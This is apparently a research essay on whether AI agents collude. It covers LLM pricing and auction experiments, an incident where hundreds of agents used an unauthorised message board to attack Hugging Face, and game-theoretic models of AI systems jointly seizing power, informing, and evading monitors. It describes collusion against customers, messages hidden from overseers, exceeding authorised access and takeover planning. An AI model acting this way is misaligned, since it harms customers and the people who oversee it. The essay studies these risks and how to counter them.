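The all-GPT markets had the highest prices. Prices drifted above the monopoly level in most runs, and so many customers stopped buying that the sellers earned less than they would have by competing. The agents' notes contained a rule to stay close to the other sellers' prices, but no profit calculations. Someone who looked only at profits would wrongly conclude that these markets were competitive.

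In four of the all-Gemini runs, the price stayed at 3.00, where all four agents had started. Each agent earned about 0.034 per period, less than half the competitive profit. If one had cut its price to 1.80, it would have earned about 0.54 in the next period, sixteen times as much. It would have been better off even if the others had then competed forever.

The agents kept that price because they had stopped experimenting. No threat could have been holding it in place, although they called it a stable cooperative equilibrium in their notes. Language models can therefore make the same mistake that Abada and Lambin found in older programs, and their high prices need the same scrutiny.

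Four copies of the same model can also find a focal point before they have any history to learn from. Every Gemini agent in every run opened at 3.00, and every Claude agent opened at 2.50, though neither price was very profitable.

Lee used the cheapest version of each company's model and set its reasoning as low as possible. More capable models may behave quite differently. GPT-5.2, with its reasoning set high, kept prices well above the competitive level in the two-seller experiment, so the drifting prices in Lee's study are probably more typical of a small model than of OpenAI's models in general.

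### Does mixing models help?

Mixing models didn't reliably reduce collusion. Across all the mixed markets, sellers obtained 31% of the monopoly gain, compared with 40% in markets with four copies of one model, but the difference was not statistically significant. Which models were in the mixture mattered more. Gemini started with high prices and stopped adjusting them while they were still high, so it tended to raise the price at which a market settled. Claude started lower and followed its rivals down in the early periods.

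The market with one of each model came closest to competition. It was the only mixture whose difference from the unmixed markets remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so the effect of adding any particular model is uncertain.

One unstable model, GPT, was enough to keep prices moving in most runs. Prices settled in only 11 of the 100 runs that included GPT, compared with 102 of the 120 without it. GPT acted rather like a maverick, but customers didn't always benefit. With two GPT and two Gemini sellers, the average price was still 2.06, just above the monopoly level.

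Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found much the same in 2026 with pairs of models from OpenAI, xAI and Google, and also tested ways to enforce competition. Their agents chose how much of two products to supply, in a setting that Lin and colleagues had used in 2024. Lin's agents divided the market without communicating, each withdrawing from the product that the other could make more cheaply. According to Lee, models from different companies colluded about as much as two copies of one model.

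These experiments all use simulated customers that follow a fixed formula and don't bargain, complain to a regulator or replace an AI system that keeps overcharging them. The experiments can show that rival agents sometimes settle on high prices, but not how long those prices would last once people noticed.

### The model that raised the price earned less

In the mixed markets, sellers didn't share the gains equally. DeepSeek agents earned more than the Claude agents they were paired with, Claude earned more than Gemini, and all three earned more than GPT. Of the three models that colluded, Gemini did the most to raise prices and earned the least. In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. Because its price was six cents lower, DeepSeek got 87% of the monopoly gain, while Gemini got 59%.

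When Fish and her co-authors paired GPT-4 agents with different instructions, the agent whose instructions mentioned undercutting charged less than its rival and earned more. In Ortner's model of a cartel, by contrast, the leader can keep most of the business. A leader that raises its own price as an example to others can't count on this, because the followers can charge slightly less.

Keppo's experiments with agents of different sizes suggest that a leader need not accept this. In the run described in detail, the larger model held its price fairly steady until the smaller one stopped experimenting and settled into a narrow range. The larger model then charged 1.75 against the other's 1.80, and so took more of the customers.

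Gemini and Claude mostly did not respond to small price cuts by lowering their own prices. In the first 30 periods, both lowered their prices about half the time when a rival newly undercut them. Later, Gemini did so 22% of the time and Claude 18%. This looks like weak punishment. If a firm that cheated in this market had only a one in five chance each period of triggering a permanent return to competition, the critical discount factor would rise from 0.56 to 0.87.

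But most of these cuts were small, and ignoring them may have been sensible. Gemini still earned far more alongside DeepSeek than it would have in a price war. The experiment doesn't show how either model would respond if a rival cut its price from 2.05 to 1.60.

We can't tell from the agents' notes whether they expected punishment. DeepSeek agents mentioned price wars in 53% of their notes and Gemini agents in 26%. Claude agents mentioned them in only 4% and wrote far more about stability and holding prices, yet four Claude agents together kept prices high more reliably than agents of any other single model did. Claude could have been responding to a threat that it didn't write down, since a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. It may also just tend to leave prices alone once they stop moving.

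### When agents can send messages

The pricing agents could communicate only through their prices. In the auctions described in *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, agents could also send messages. Each auction had three buyers and three sellers, all language models, and lasted eight rounds. The instructions told every agent to maximise its profit and explained how to send messages, but didn't suggest what to write.

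With every model tested, sellers used the channel to propose minimum prices or take turns at winning. A Gemini 2.5 Pro agent, for example, told the three sellers what price each should ask so that all would trade at a high price. This is explicit collusion, so the sellers don't have to guess the terms, which was the difficulty that stopped Keppo's five agents.

OpenAI's o3 then read the transcripts and scored each agent's conduct out of 10 for illegality. Grok 4 scored at least 7 in 75% of its games, DeepSeek R1 in 71%, Claude Opus 4 in 36% and Grok 3 Beta, the lowest, in 19%. These numbers are rough, and o3 was also one of the models in the auctions.

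The scores also mix two very different kinds of conduct. When sellers couldn't message each other, some made private deals with buyers instead. One DeepSeek R1 agent told a buyer to bid 50 while it asked for 14, so that they would trade at the midpoint, 32, and shut out the other sellers. The scorer gave this 10 out of 10. But a seller that makes a private deal with a buyer to get ahead of the other sellers is competing with them, not colluding with them. The same willingness to make secret deals could therefore hurt buyers in one setting and help them in another.

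The instructions probably made collusion more likely too. Each agent was told that it was only an execution algorithm and that another system would handle risk checks. An agent with broader responsibilities, or one told that the buyers were people, might have been more careful.

These agents didn't try to hide what they were doing, so anyone who read their messages could have caught them. More careful agents might be harder to catch. The CMA describes a 2024 experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which AI agents that had been told not to share certain information learned to hide it in an innocent-looking message about the weather. Such a message could carry the sales figures that, in Awaya and Krishna's theory, expose secret price cuts.

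### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test run by OpenAI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published its findings in August. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they seemed to be attacking more to learn how the test was scored than to steal the answers.

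The agents found a way to communicate that their developer hadn't given them, and hundreds of them worked together against an outside organisation. In one way, this is more convincing evidence than a simulated market, because nobody had designed it as an experiment on cooperation. But the agents all belonged to one developer, were taking the same kind of test and weren't competing for customers, so we can't infer from the incident whether systems from rival companies would give up business to protect each other.

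Whether any agent objected or reported the attack matters to the humans involved, because an agent that stays out and keeps quiet gives them no warning. About 500 of the agents on the message board didn't join the attack, but that doesn't mean they objected. Some may have been busy with something else or never have seen the plan.

According to OpenAI, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face made it public on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If any agent tried to warn a human, the warning apparently didn't reach anyone who could act on it in time.

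If the 1,200 agents had decided independently, even a slight tendency to report would probably have led to at least one report. With a 1% chance of reporting each, the chance of at least one report would be over 99.999%. At 0.1% each, it would still be about 70%. But agents that run the same model, or closely related ones, don't decide independently. If one has a reason to keep quiet, the others probably have it too, so adding a thousand more copies may add little protection. A group that included other developers' models, or agents with different instructions, would be a better test of whether any agent would report.

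## Where does the comparison with a price cartel fail?

A price cartel holds together because members that cheat risk losing future business. A joint seizure of power happens only once, so that threat couldn't stop the AI systems from cheating each other afterwards. They would need some other reason to keep cooperating.

### Betrayal after a seizure

Suppose two AI systems have together taken control of the world's data centres and agreed to keep half each. Each would rather have them all. In a price cartel, a firm whose partner cheats can retaliate next month, but an AI system whose partner cheats might lose every computer it runs on and be unable to retaliate.

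*Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, illustrates this problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, though both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. With no sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can credibly promise to keep one. Caring more about the future doesn't help, because the victim of a betrayal is dead and can't retaliate.

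Whether a truce can last depends on how much it helps to attack first. Let F be one side's chance of winning if it attacks first, and S its chance if the other side does. In Fearon's model, some division of the gains can last only if F − S is less than the combined harm that fighting would do to the two sides, measured as a share of everything at stake.

If F is 0.7, S is 0.3 and each side loses 0.15 by fighting, each system expects 0.55 from a surprise attack. They can't both have 55% of the data centres, so at least one of them will always have a reason to attack. If F is 0.6 and S is 0.4, each expects only 0.45, and any division between 45:55 and 55:45 can last. Backup copies in many places would narrow the gap between F and S, while software that could disable a rival within seconds would widen it.

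Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes wars by itself. European leaders apparently thought this advantage was very large in July 1914, but they didn't conclude that no agreement could prevent war. Fearon thinks the advantage mostly makes other disputes harder to settle, because it leaves fewer deals that both sides would keep to.

### Dividing the gains

A price cartel can correct an unfair division later, as the lysine producers did by buying from each other. After a seizure, the strongest systems may have no reason to correct anything. Suppose 20 systems agree to take 5% each, but any 11 of them could overpower the other nine. The 11 would then hold about 9% each. Six of the 11 could then do the same to the other five. A system that foresees this might refuse to join the first attack because it could be a victim of the second, but it can't be sure that others will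 refuse too.

The prospect of infighting doesn't rule out a joint seizure. If every system is equally likely to end up among the winners, each still expects 5% of the prize on average, minus its losses from the fighting. Infighting would deter them only if it was likely to destroy much of the prize, or if they strongly disliked risk.

The AI systems also have to agree on their shares beforehand. A system that could win more by fighting can demand more, so each gains by overstating its strength. Fearon shows that claims a side can make without risk or sacrifice are useless here, because a weak side would make the same claims as a strong one. In July 1914, Russian warnings had little effect on German leaders, who expected some bluster.

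Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that humans and AI systems would be especially prone to such misjudgments, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure. Two AI systems would have the same trouble judging each other unless they could measure AI capabilities much better than humans can.

### A partner that is growing stronger

Even systems that know each other's strength exactly may be unable to keep a deal if one expects to grow stronger. Suppose systems A and B share resources worth 1 point per period. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, having all the resources forever is worth 10 points. If they fight now, each loses 1 point and has an even chance of taking everything, so each expects 4 points. Both would prefer any lasting division that gave each more than 4.

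But next period A will finish a new data centre, and B would then have only a 20% chance of winning. B could then expect only 1 point from fighting, so A would have no reason to leave it more than that. A can offer B at most everything for the current period, which is worth 1 point. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 points to B, so B attacks now, which is worth 4.

This is Fearon's model of preventive war. B attacks because it fears the terms it would have to accept in peace, not because it fears that A will attack later. With these numbers, B attacks if its chance of winning is about to fall below roughly 43%.

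Patience stabilizes a price cartel but makes this problem worse. If δ were 0.99 and war destroyed the same share of the total prize, B would attack if its chance of winning were about to fall below 49.4%. The more B cares about the distant future, the less one generous period can make up for a permanently worse deal.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) found that large, rapid shifts in power underlie preventive wars, first strikes and conflicts over sources of future power. AI systems could face such shifts more often than countries do, since a new version may be much more capable than the last.

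The rising side can sometimes prevent war by giving away some of its new strength. In 19th-century Europe, countries that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some as well. System A could give B part of the new data centre before it opens, which is easier because computing power is easy to divide. Fearon notes that a dispute over strategic land leads to war only if even the smallest possible transfer would sharply change the odds of winning. A could also share a new training method, but B would have to trust that A had left nothing out.

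Rivalry could also make a seizure of power happen sooner. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) points out that if two AI systems have goals contrary to humans', one might move against humans first to gain an advantage over the other. Humans would then face a less prepared opponent, but they would face it sooner.

### Would readable code or a joint successor help?

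In Fearon's model, B already understands A perfectly, so letting B read A's goals wouldn't solve the problem. B needs proof that A will keep the deal once A is stronger. Programs that can read each other can provide such proof if their code never changes. But an AI system usually grows stronger by being retrained or replaced, so a promise B verified in today's weights may not hold for next month's. A's owner could also retrain A without asking either system.

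The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists interpretability tools among the ways AI systems might make their commitments verifiable. But *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that others can exploit an agent that commits to cooperating unconditionally, and warns of a race to commit first. If two systems each bind themselves to accept no less than 60% of the gains, they can't reach a deal, even though both would prefer a deal to none.

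Two AI systems would avoid the problem of shifting power by merging into a single successor, because neither would be left to outgrow the other. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared this with two companies deciding whether to trade or merge. Companies that merge no longer have to negotiate and enforce contracts with each other, but they spend more on making managers act in the owners' interests. He suggested that AI systems might find merging much more attractive than companies do.

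The handover itself need not be risky. The systems could program the successor to act entirely for either system if the other failed to hand over its resources, so neither would lose by going first.

Timing is a bigger obstacle. Because humans own the computers, the systems would have to seize power before they could merge into a successor, and until then they would face the gunslingers' problem. Even if they agreed on the successor's design in advance, each would have to trust the other not to strike before the merger.

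To build a joint successor, rival AI systems would also need a reliable way to give it the goals they agreed on. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that AI systems have much the same reasons as humans to fear more capable systems, unless they have solved the problem of controlling those systems' goals. A joint successor would therefore be safe for the rival systems only if they had solved this problem, which humans have not.

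### When would a member inform?

Before the seizure, any member could warn humans. Let R be the reward humans offer for informing, and c the chance that they honour it. Let W be the value of everything the seizure would bring, n the number of systems that would share it equally, p the chance that it succeeds if this member stays silent, and L the member's loss if it fails. A member gains by informing if

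c·R > p·W/n − (1 − p)·L.

The left side is the reward a member can expect from humans, and the right side is what it can expect from staying silent. Suppose 20 members would split a prize of 1,000 points equally, success and failure are equally likely, and each member loses 20 points on failure. Silence is then worth 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 20 = 15 points to each member. An offered reward of 30 points is worth more than that if the member thinks humans are more likely than not to deliver it.

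| Sharers | Chance of success | Loss on failure | Value of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 20 | 15 |
| 5 | 50% | 20 | 90 |
| 20 | 90% | 20 | 43 |
| 20 | 20% | 20 | −6 |
| 20 | 50% | 60 | −5 |

In the last two rows, a member would inform even without a reward, because it expects to lose by staying silent. Adding members makes informing more attractive if nothing else changes, but it may also make the seizure more likely to succeed. If going from 20 members to 40 raised p from 50% to 90%, silence would be worth 20.5 points instead of 15, even though each share would be half as large.

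The inequality leaves out any revenge on the informer. If the other systems could identify and harm it, humans would have to offer more.

### Twenty systems or one decision

A seizure fails if even one member gives a convincing warning in time. If each of 20 members gives such a warning with probability 0.05, the chance that all stay silent is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, when they decide independently, and 0.95 when they all make the same decision. Groups of identical copies fall between these two cases.

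| Members of the plot | Independent decisions | Chance that nobody informs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 different systems | 20 | 36% |
| 10 systems with 2 copies each | 10 | 60% |
| 4 systems with 5 copies each | 4 | 81% |
| 20 copies of one system | 1 | 95% |

A long preparation gives members more chances to inform on the others. If each of 20 independent members had a 1% chance of informing each month, the chance that nobody informed for a year would be 9%. If all 20 always made the same decision, it would be 89%.

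Members that decide independently also have more reason to doubt each other. Suppose the seizure would succeed 80% of the time if nobody informed, with a prize of 1,000 points and a loss of 20. A member that thinks each of the other 19 has a 5% chance of informing would put the chance of success at 30%. Silence would then be worth about 1 point, so even a small reward would make it inform. The others can work this out too, which makes them more likely to inform. But if a member knows that all 20 decide alike, it can count on the others to stay silent whenever it does, so silence is worth 36 points.

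Copies of one system are the obvious example of systems that decide alike. Thane Ruthenis argues in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* that very capable systems would also come to think alike, even if they started out different, because there are only so many good ways to reason. But systems that reason equally well can still choose differently if they have different things to gain or lose. A system that expects a small share of the gains from collusion, or has an unusually good relationship with its developer, may report the collusion when the others wouldn't.

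### Would they leave humans out?

Yudkowsky thinks sufficiently capable systems would find a way past all these obstacles. In an exchange with Drexler, he argued that if 20 systems much smarter than people would all do better by cooperating than by all defecting, people shouldn't expect to trap them into defecting. In his view, the systems could cooperate because each could predict how the others think. People couldn't be part of the deal because they couldn't predict the systems nearly as well. The systems' goals wouldn't need to be similar, as long as they weren't exact opposites.

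He accepts that some possible set of 20 AI systems would include a defector, and that people might keep relatively weak systems from cooperating. But he doubts such weak systems could do enough to protect people before stronger ones arrived.

Yudkowsky moves quickly from what the systems could gain together to what they would do. Their ability to predict each other makes many outcomes stable, including some in which they inform on each other, so it doesn't determine which one they would reach. Humans can also benefit from a warning without understanding the informer's whole mind. If it gives them the plotters' messages or the location of a hidden program, they can check the evidence without trusting the informer. The informer has to trust the humans to keep their promise, but it can judge them by how they have treated earlier informers.

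Ruthenis thinks the systems wouldn't need to predict each other so precisely, because communicating faster and in more detail than they do with people would be enough. He imagines a tribe that tries to play two colonising nations against each other by offering to help one of them in return for protection. The offer is attractive at first, but the colonisers meet each other much more often than they meet the tribe. The nation that received the offer uses it to bargain with the other, which makes a better one, and eventually the two make a deal at the tribe's expense.

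One reader replied to Ruthenis that colonial powers mostly fought each other rather than colluding, that tribes picked sides, and that the choice of ally seems to have mattered. The Cherokee, for example, fared much better than the Pequot. Ruthenis asked how often colonised peoples had ended up better off by playing both sides. Rival powers can fail to collude while the people caught between them still lose, so this history is poor evidence for collusion but also gives humans little reason to expect a good outcome.

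Fast communication would help the systems agree on terms and correct misunderstandings, but it wouldn't help B trust a promise that A will have a strong incentive to break next year. That trust requires a way to make the promise binding, which the systems may lack even if they exchange a million messages a day.

Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of Quora, made a related objection to Yudkowsky. He argued that prosecutors and defence lawyers share a jargon and deal with each other more than with the citizens they represent, yet the legal system mostly works. Yudkowsky replied that lawyers couldn't easily wipe out everyone else. So even if AI systems could cooperate as well as lawyers do, the danger would depend on how likely a takeover was to succeed and how much they would gain from it.

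Ruthenis similarly argues that a human reward of two more paperclips would hardly interest a system that was negotiating with others over how to divide the galaxy. Under the inequality, if W were a million points instead of 1,000, a 60% chance of a 30-point reward would persuade a member of a group of 20 to inform only if the seizure had less than a 0.08% chance of success.

This assumes that a thousand times the resources are worth a thousand times as much to the system, which may not be true of many goals. Suppose a system can choose between a secure 20% of some resource and an even chance of getting half of it or nothing. The gamble is better if value rises in proportion to the amount (0.25 against 0.20), but the secure share is better if value rises with the square root of the amount (0.45 against 0.35). A system that values resources in the second way might prefer a guaranteed place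 in a world that humans still run.

### Is it zero-sum?

Critics of Yudkowsky and Ruthenis argue that AI systems with different goals have no more reason to ally with each other than with humans. Each would want the same resources for a different purpose, a situation one critic called zero-sum. That critic predicted that any alliance would end as soon as one member could overpower the rest.

Two systems are in a zero-sum game only if every outcome that is better for one is equally worse for the other. Suppose each gets 1 point if it takes control, and no points if its rival does or if humans switch both systems off. A plan to defeat humans and then toss a coin for control is worth half a point to each, while being switched off is worth nothing. Both gain from the plan, so the game isn't zero-sum. It would be zero-sum if each lost a point whenever its rival took control, because the coin toss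 would then be worth nothing to either of them. But that would require their goals to be exact opposites, which is unlikely for systems that merely want different things.

The critics have a better argument if humans are also a possible ally. Suppose any two of A, B and the humans can defeat the third and divide 100 points. If A and B agree to take 50 each, the humans can offer A 60 and keep 40, which leaves both A and the humans better off. B can then offer the humans 50, and so on. The party left out of an alliance can always make one of its members a better offer, so nothing in the game itself favours an alliance between the two AI systems.

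Humans are at a disadvantage only if they have too little to offer an alliance or if their promises are worth less than an AI system's. Today they have a lot to offer because they own the computers and can switch systems off. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that a binding arrangement between humans and AI is most likely to work if they make it while humans still have this leverage. Later, it would have to restrain systems that might outthink whoever enforced it.

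Critics also expect that some systems would care about people at least partly. Those systems would share a goal, while the others would be allies only out of necessity. The critics compare the two groups to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. Such partial alignment seems plausible, since developers try to train their systems to have it, and different systems' flaws might partly cancel out. But a coalition that cares about humans would still have to win, and it might protect them while changing them in ways they wouldn't want.

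Its members might also leave the work to each other. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* points out that care for humans is a public good among systems that care about them, because what one gives humans also benefits the others. The same problem applies to warning humans. Suppose each system values a warning at 10 points, whoever gives it, but loses 2 by giving one itself. If two such systems each hope the other will speak up, and each gives a warning with the probability that leaves both indifferent between speaking up and staying silent, the chance that neither does is 4%. With 20 such systems, it is about 18%. Adding well-meaning systems can therefore make it more likely that none of them warns humans.

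### Differences in everyday dealings

AI systems that only want better terms from humans, and do not plan to seize power, would also differ from a price cartel in several ways.

Firms in a cartel all want money, so they can compensate each other easily. AI systems might want things that are harder to trade, such as freedom from a particular kind of oversight when only one of them can have that freedom. They could draw lots for it, but the loser might not accept the result. Powell argues that this is why disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems.

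Human cartels also have to fear the authorities, who ended most of the international cartels that Levenstein and Suslow studied. A competition authority can fine an AI company, but the fine may not deter a system with goals of its own. Humans can retrain or withdraw the system, but a system that expects to be replaced next month anyway has little to lose. In the example with 20 sharers and an even chance of success, setting L to zero raises the value of silence from 15 points to 25.

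The authorities may also depend on AI systems to find the culprits. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* models monitors that come from the same population as the systems they watch, so the chance of catching a misaligned system falls as misaligned systems become more common. Suppose aligned systems leave humans 20% of their resources, while misaligned ones keep everything unless they are caught, in which case they lose it all. If half of the misaligned systems would be caught if all the monitors were honest, misaligned systems die out when they start below 60% of the population and take over when they start above it.

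People may be unable to tell whether an informer's report is true. A customer can easily check whether one contract reviewer charges less than another, but not whether a rival's safety report conceals a subtle flaw. Suppose one system in a hundred is colluding, and an informer reports every colluding system but also accuses 5% of innocent ones, by mistake or to harm a competitor. Only about 17% of its accusations would be true.

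Rewarding every accusation encourages false ones, but if humans reward only what they can confirm, an honest informer may get nothing. If they could confirm 40% of true reports, they would have to offer more than 37.5 points to persuade a member that values silence at 15 points to inform.

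## What could humans do to make collusion fail?

Competition authorities and large buyers already have ways to break up collusion between firms. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts these tools into five groups and describes what each would look like among AI systems. The paper is mostly conceptual and reports no original experiments.

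| Tool | What it attacks | Version for AI systems | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | The profit from colluding | Lower rewards, loss of tools or of access to customers | Deciding which system to blame, when developers can easily copy or alter it |
| Leniency and informer rewards | Trust between colluders | Immunity or payment for the first system to report | Checking the report |
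| Monitoring and audits | Secrecy towards the authorities | Logs of messages, actions and memory | Telling collusion from similar systems that happen to act alike |
| Market design | The ability to see and punish cheating | Sealed bids, restricted messages, changing partners | Useful cooperation suffers too |
| Governance | The influence of the regulated over their regulators | Independent auditors, staged release, a human-operated off switch | Humans can't review millions of interactions a day |

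### The race to report

A leniency programme gives immunity to the first cartel member to report the cartel. When the European Commission fined a group of truck makers 2.93 billion euros in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel.

Suppose the authorities are investigating a cartel of two companies. If neither confesses, there is a 20% chance that both are convicted and lose 100 points each. If they are not convicted, each gains 60 points from further collusion. So if both stay silent, each company's expected payoff is 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 100 = 28 points.

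Now the authorities offer immunity to whichever company reports first. A company that reports alone pays nothing but loses the future profits, so it ends up with zero, and its partner loses 100. If both report, each has an even chance of being first, so it loses 50 on average. A company that fully trusts its partner still stays silent, but if it thinks its partner is more than 36% likely to report, it does better to report.

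If the investigators find evidence that raises the chance of conviction to 50%, both staying silent is worth −20 points. Each company then reports even if it trusts the other. Leniency therefore works best when cartels already have reason to fear an investigation. Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall estimated in 2015 that 80 to 90% of leniency applications in the United States came after the Department of Justice had begun investigating. In a 2023 submission to the OECD, the US government recommended combining leniency with other ways of detecting cartels and with encouragement for whistleblowers.

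It's hard to measure how well leniency works because nobody can count the cartels that remain hidden. A successful programme should first expose more cartels and later leave fewer to find, because fewer companies form them. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, Miller (2009) tested a model that predicts this pattern on all US cartel indictments and similar charges over 20 years. The results were consistent with leniency both exposing and deterring cartels.

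Other evidence is weaker. In the sample of 524 US cartels, a stronger amnesty policy had no significant effect on when cartels broke up, though there were signs that fewer formed. Brenner found no evidence that the European Commission's first leniency programme, from 1996, made collusion harder.

A badly designed programme can even lower the fines that cartel members expect to pay. Suppose five companies would each be fined 100 points if convicted, and half of investigations lead to a conviction. Each company then expects to pay 50 points if the cartel is investigated. If the authority offers a 60% discount to every company that cooperates, they can all confess and pay 40. If only the first to confess gets immunity and all five confess, the other four pay 100 each, for an average of 80. The general discount secures more convictions, so it may still end some cartels sooner, but it also makes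 forming a cartel less risky.

Cartels can also exploit leniency. *Strategic leniency* (2020) describes companies using it to punish a member that cheats, to leave a cartel safely, or to accuse rivals of a cartel that never existed. If a programme links leniency across products, a company might form a minor cartel just to have something to confess if the authorities get close to discovering a more valuable one. An AI system could similarly report a small deception to draw attention away from a large one.

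### What a report from an AI system would need

Firms that collude tacitly have often broken no law, so they have no fine to escape by confessing. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority now offers leniency to firms that exchange sensitive information through a shared algorithm, and up to £250,000 to anyone who reports illegal cartel activity. Neither offer covers firms whose programs merely learned not to undercut each other.

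The owner of an AI system can retrain or withdraw it without proving a crime, so the owner can also offer not to do so if the system admits to tacit collusion. The offer will work only if the system believes it. In 1993, the United States made its own promise to companies more credible by making immunity automatic for the first one to report collusion before an investigation began. Officials had previously had more discretion. Developers could publish a similar rule and build a record of keeping it.

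An authority that grants a system immunity for reporting collusion may also need to protect the system's developer, at least where the developer didn't intend the collusion. Otherwise, a report could expose the developer to a fine, giving it a reason to train the next version not to report. The reward must also suit the system's goals, since money paid to its owner would motivate only a system that pursues its owner's profit.

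Human informers can hand over emails that an investigator can check. Idowu and colleagues point out that an AI system might offer only a summary or an estimated probability, which may be much harder to verify. A useful report would therefore cite specific messages or transactions.

Some systems may have nothing to confess because they learned to keep prices high without recognizing that they were colluding. Banerjee's 2023 proposal, which Idowu and his co-authors describe, avoids this problem by rewarding price cuts instead of confessions. The authority guarantees the revenue of the first seller to cut its price, but pays only if the others retaliate.

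Suppose this guarantee gives a contract reviewer 300 dollars a month after retaliation, when it would otherwise earn nothing. The critical discount factor then rises from 0.67 to 0.80. If the guarantee is 600 dollars, as much as the reviewer earned by colluding, no reviewer is patient enough to keep the price high. In theory the authority never has to pay, because the reviewers start competing as soon as it makes the offer.

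Rivals also cut their prices in ordinary competition, so the authority would have to know that the original price was collusive. The systems might also take turns colluding and claiming the guarantee.

### Larger orders

Large buyers can make cheating more profitable by combining their orders. *A dynamic theory of countervailing power* (Snyder, 1996) studied a buyer that can save up its orders and ask for bids on all of them at once.

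Suppose one buyer orders all 300 contract reviews each month. A reviewer that undercuts the other two would gain about 1,200 dollars that month but, at δ = 0.9, lose future profits worth 5,400 dollars, so it holds its price. If the buyer saves up ten months of orders, the gain from undercutting rises to 12,000 dollars, while the future profits at stake are still worth 5,400. The reviewers can then sustain a price of at most 6.70 dollars a review on the combined order, down from 10.

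In general, if n sellers compete for k months of orders at once and the buyer loses nothing by waiting, the critical discount factor is

k(n − 1) / (1 + k(n − 1)).

The last column of the table assumes instead that each month of delay costs the buyer 10% of a review's value.

| Months of orders combined | Gain from undercutting if waiting is free | Critical discount factor if waiting is free | Critical discount factor if waiting is costly |
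|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,200 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | $3,600 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| 10 | $12,000 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 24 | $28,800 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

For two sellers, combining ten orders raises the threshold from 0.50 to 0.91 if waiting is free.

In Snyder's model, the buyer does better by saving up its orders if the monthly price is too high. The sellers lower the monthly price to prevent this, so the buyer never has to wait. Snyder found that if the buyer loses little enough by waiting, two sellers, however patient, can't take more than about 80% of the value the buyer gets from the goods.

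Five American drug makers had been submitting identical bids of $19.1884 a bottle to sell the antibiotic tetracycline to the Veterans Administration, whose largest order was for 30,000 bottles. In 1956, a military purchasing agency asked for 94,000. Two companies kept to the old price, but Bristol-Myers bid $18.97 and Lederle bid $11.00. This is a single case, and other things about the new buyer may have mattered, but the price cuts are what the theory predicts for an unusually large order.

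Many customers can't delay their work. A contract review, for example, is little use after the customer has signed. But customers can combine future orders by contracting for the next year's work, an extension that Snyder also discusses. A customer that does this risks being tied to one system while better ones appear. A large order also tempts only systems with enough computing power to fill it, and the losing developers might leave the market, which would leave fewer rivals at the next auction.

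### Joint purchasing and sealed bids

Small customers could get some of the same benefit by buying together. Snyder (1998) compares the arrival of a large buyer to a boom in demand, which forces colluders to lower their price because cheating suddenly becomes more profitable. In his earlier model, if delay costs 10% a month and the largest buyer accounts for a quarter of the market, three sellers need a discount factor of about 0.83 to charge every buyer the full collusive price. If that buyer merges with another of the same size, the sellers need a discount factor of about 0.91.

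When buyers merge, prices fall even for buyers outside the merger, because the sellers now have less collusive profit to lose in a price war. But if a large buyer grows while the others stay the same size, the others pay more. Like a merger, a purchasing group for small businesses that hire AI systems could help even those that don't join. The group would have to be able to switch all its members' orders at once, because members that each choose their own supplier are still separate small buyers.

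Buyers can also make collusion harder by taking sealed bids. In an open auction, rivals can see an aggressive bid and punish it at once. With sealed bids, a company that undercuts the other colluders can win the order before they respond, so competition experts often recommend them. But when governments publish all the bids afterwards, they help colluders monitor one another, as Stigler predicted. A public agency buying AI services could instead let an auditor see every bid and tell the losing companies only that they lost. This would make it harder for colluders to detect cheating, but also harder for journalists and the public to spot corruption.

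### New rivals and shared data

Authorities can also protect outsiders. France's three mobile operators avoided selling cheap brands until they launched ones such as Sosh to compete with a fourth operator, Free Mobile, which entered the market in 2012. In a study cited by Idowu and his co-authors, Bourreau, Sun and Verboven interpret this as the collapse of tacit collusion. Authorities could similarly stop AI companies from buying maverick rivals and make sure that new developers can rent computing power from companies they don't compete with.

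Buying systems from different developers is a weaker safeguard, since mixing models didn't reliably reduce collusion in experiments. It may still help when the developers give their systems different goals or duties.

Replacing one colluding agent may not be enough either. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) found that language models could continue to collude after the reward that caused the collusion had stopped, even when they knew it had. When the experimenters replaced one agent, the remaining agent kept colluding, and if the reward was still available, the new agent began colluding too. Wiping all of the agents' memory ended the collusion, but wiping only part of it often didn't.

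Authorities have also restricted the data that rivals share. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in 2024 over software that recommended rents to competing landlords using their confidential data. A settlement the department proposed in November 2025 would bar the software from using competitors' private data to set current rents, and would let RealPage train its models on that data only if it was at least a year old. An AI developer could cause the same problem if its model worked for several competitors and used one company's confidential data to advise the others.

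Restricting public announcements can also make collusion harder. In 2016 the European Commission got container shipping lines to stop announcing price rises they weren't committed to, because these announcements let them signal their intentions without risk. A rule could likewise let AI systems publish prices that customers can buy at, but ban statements about what they might charge next month.

### Designing systems that can't easily collude

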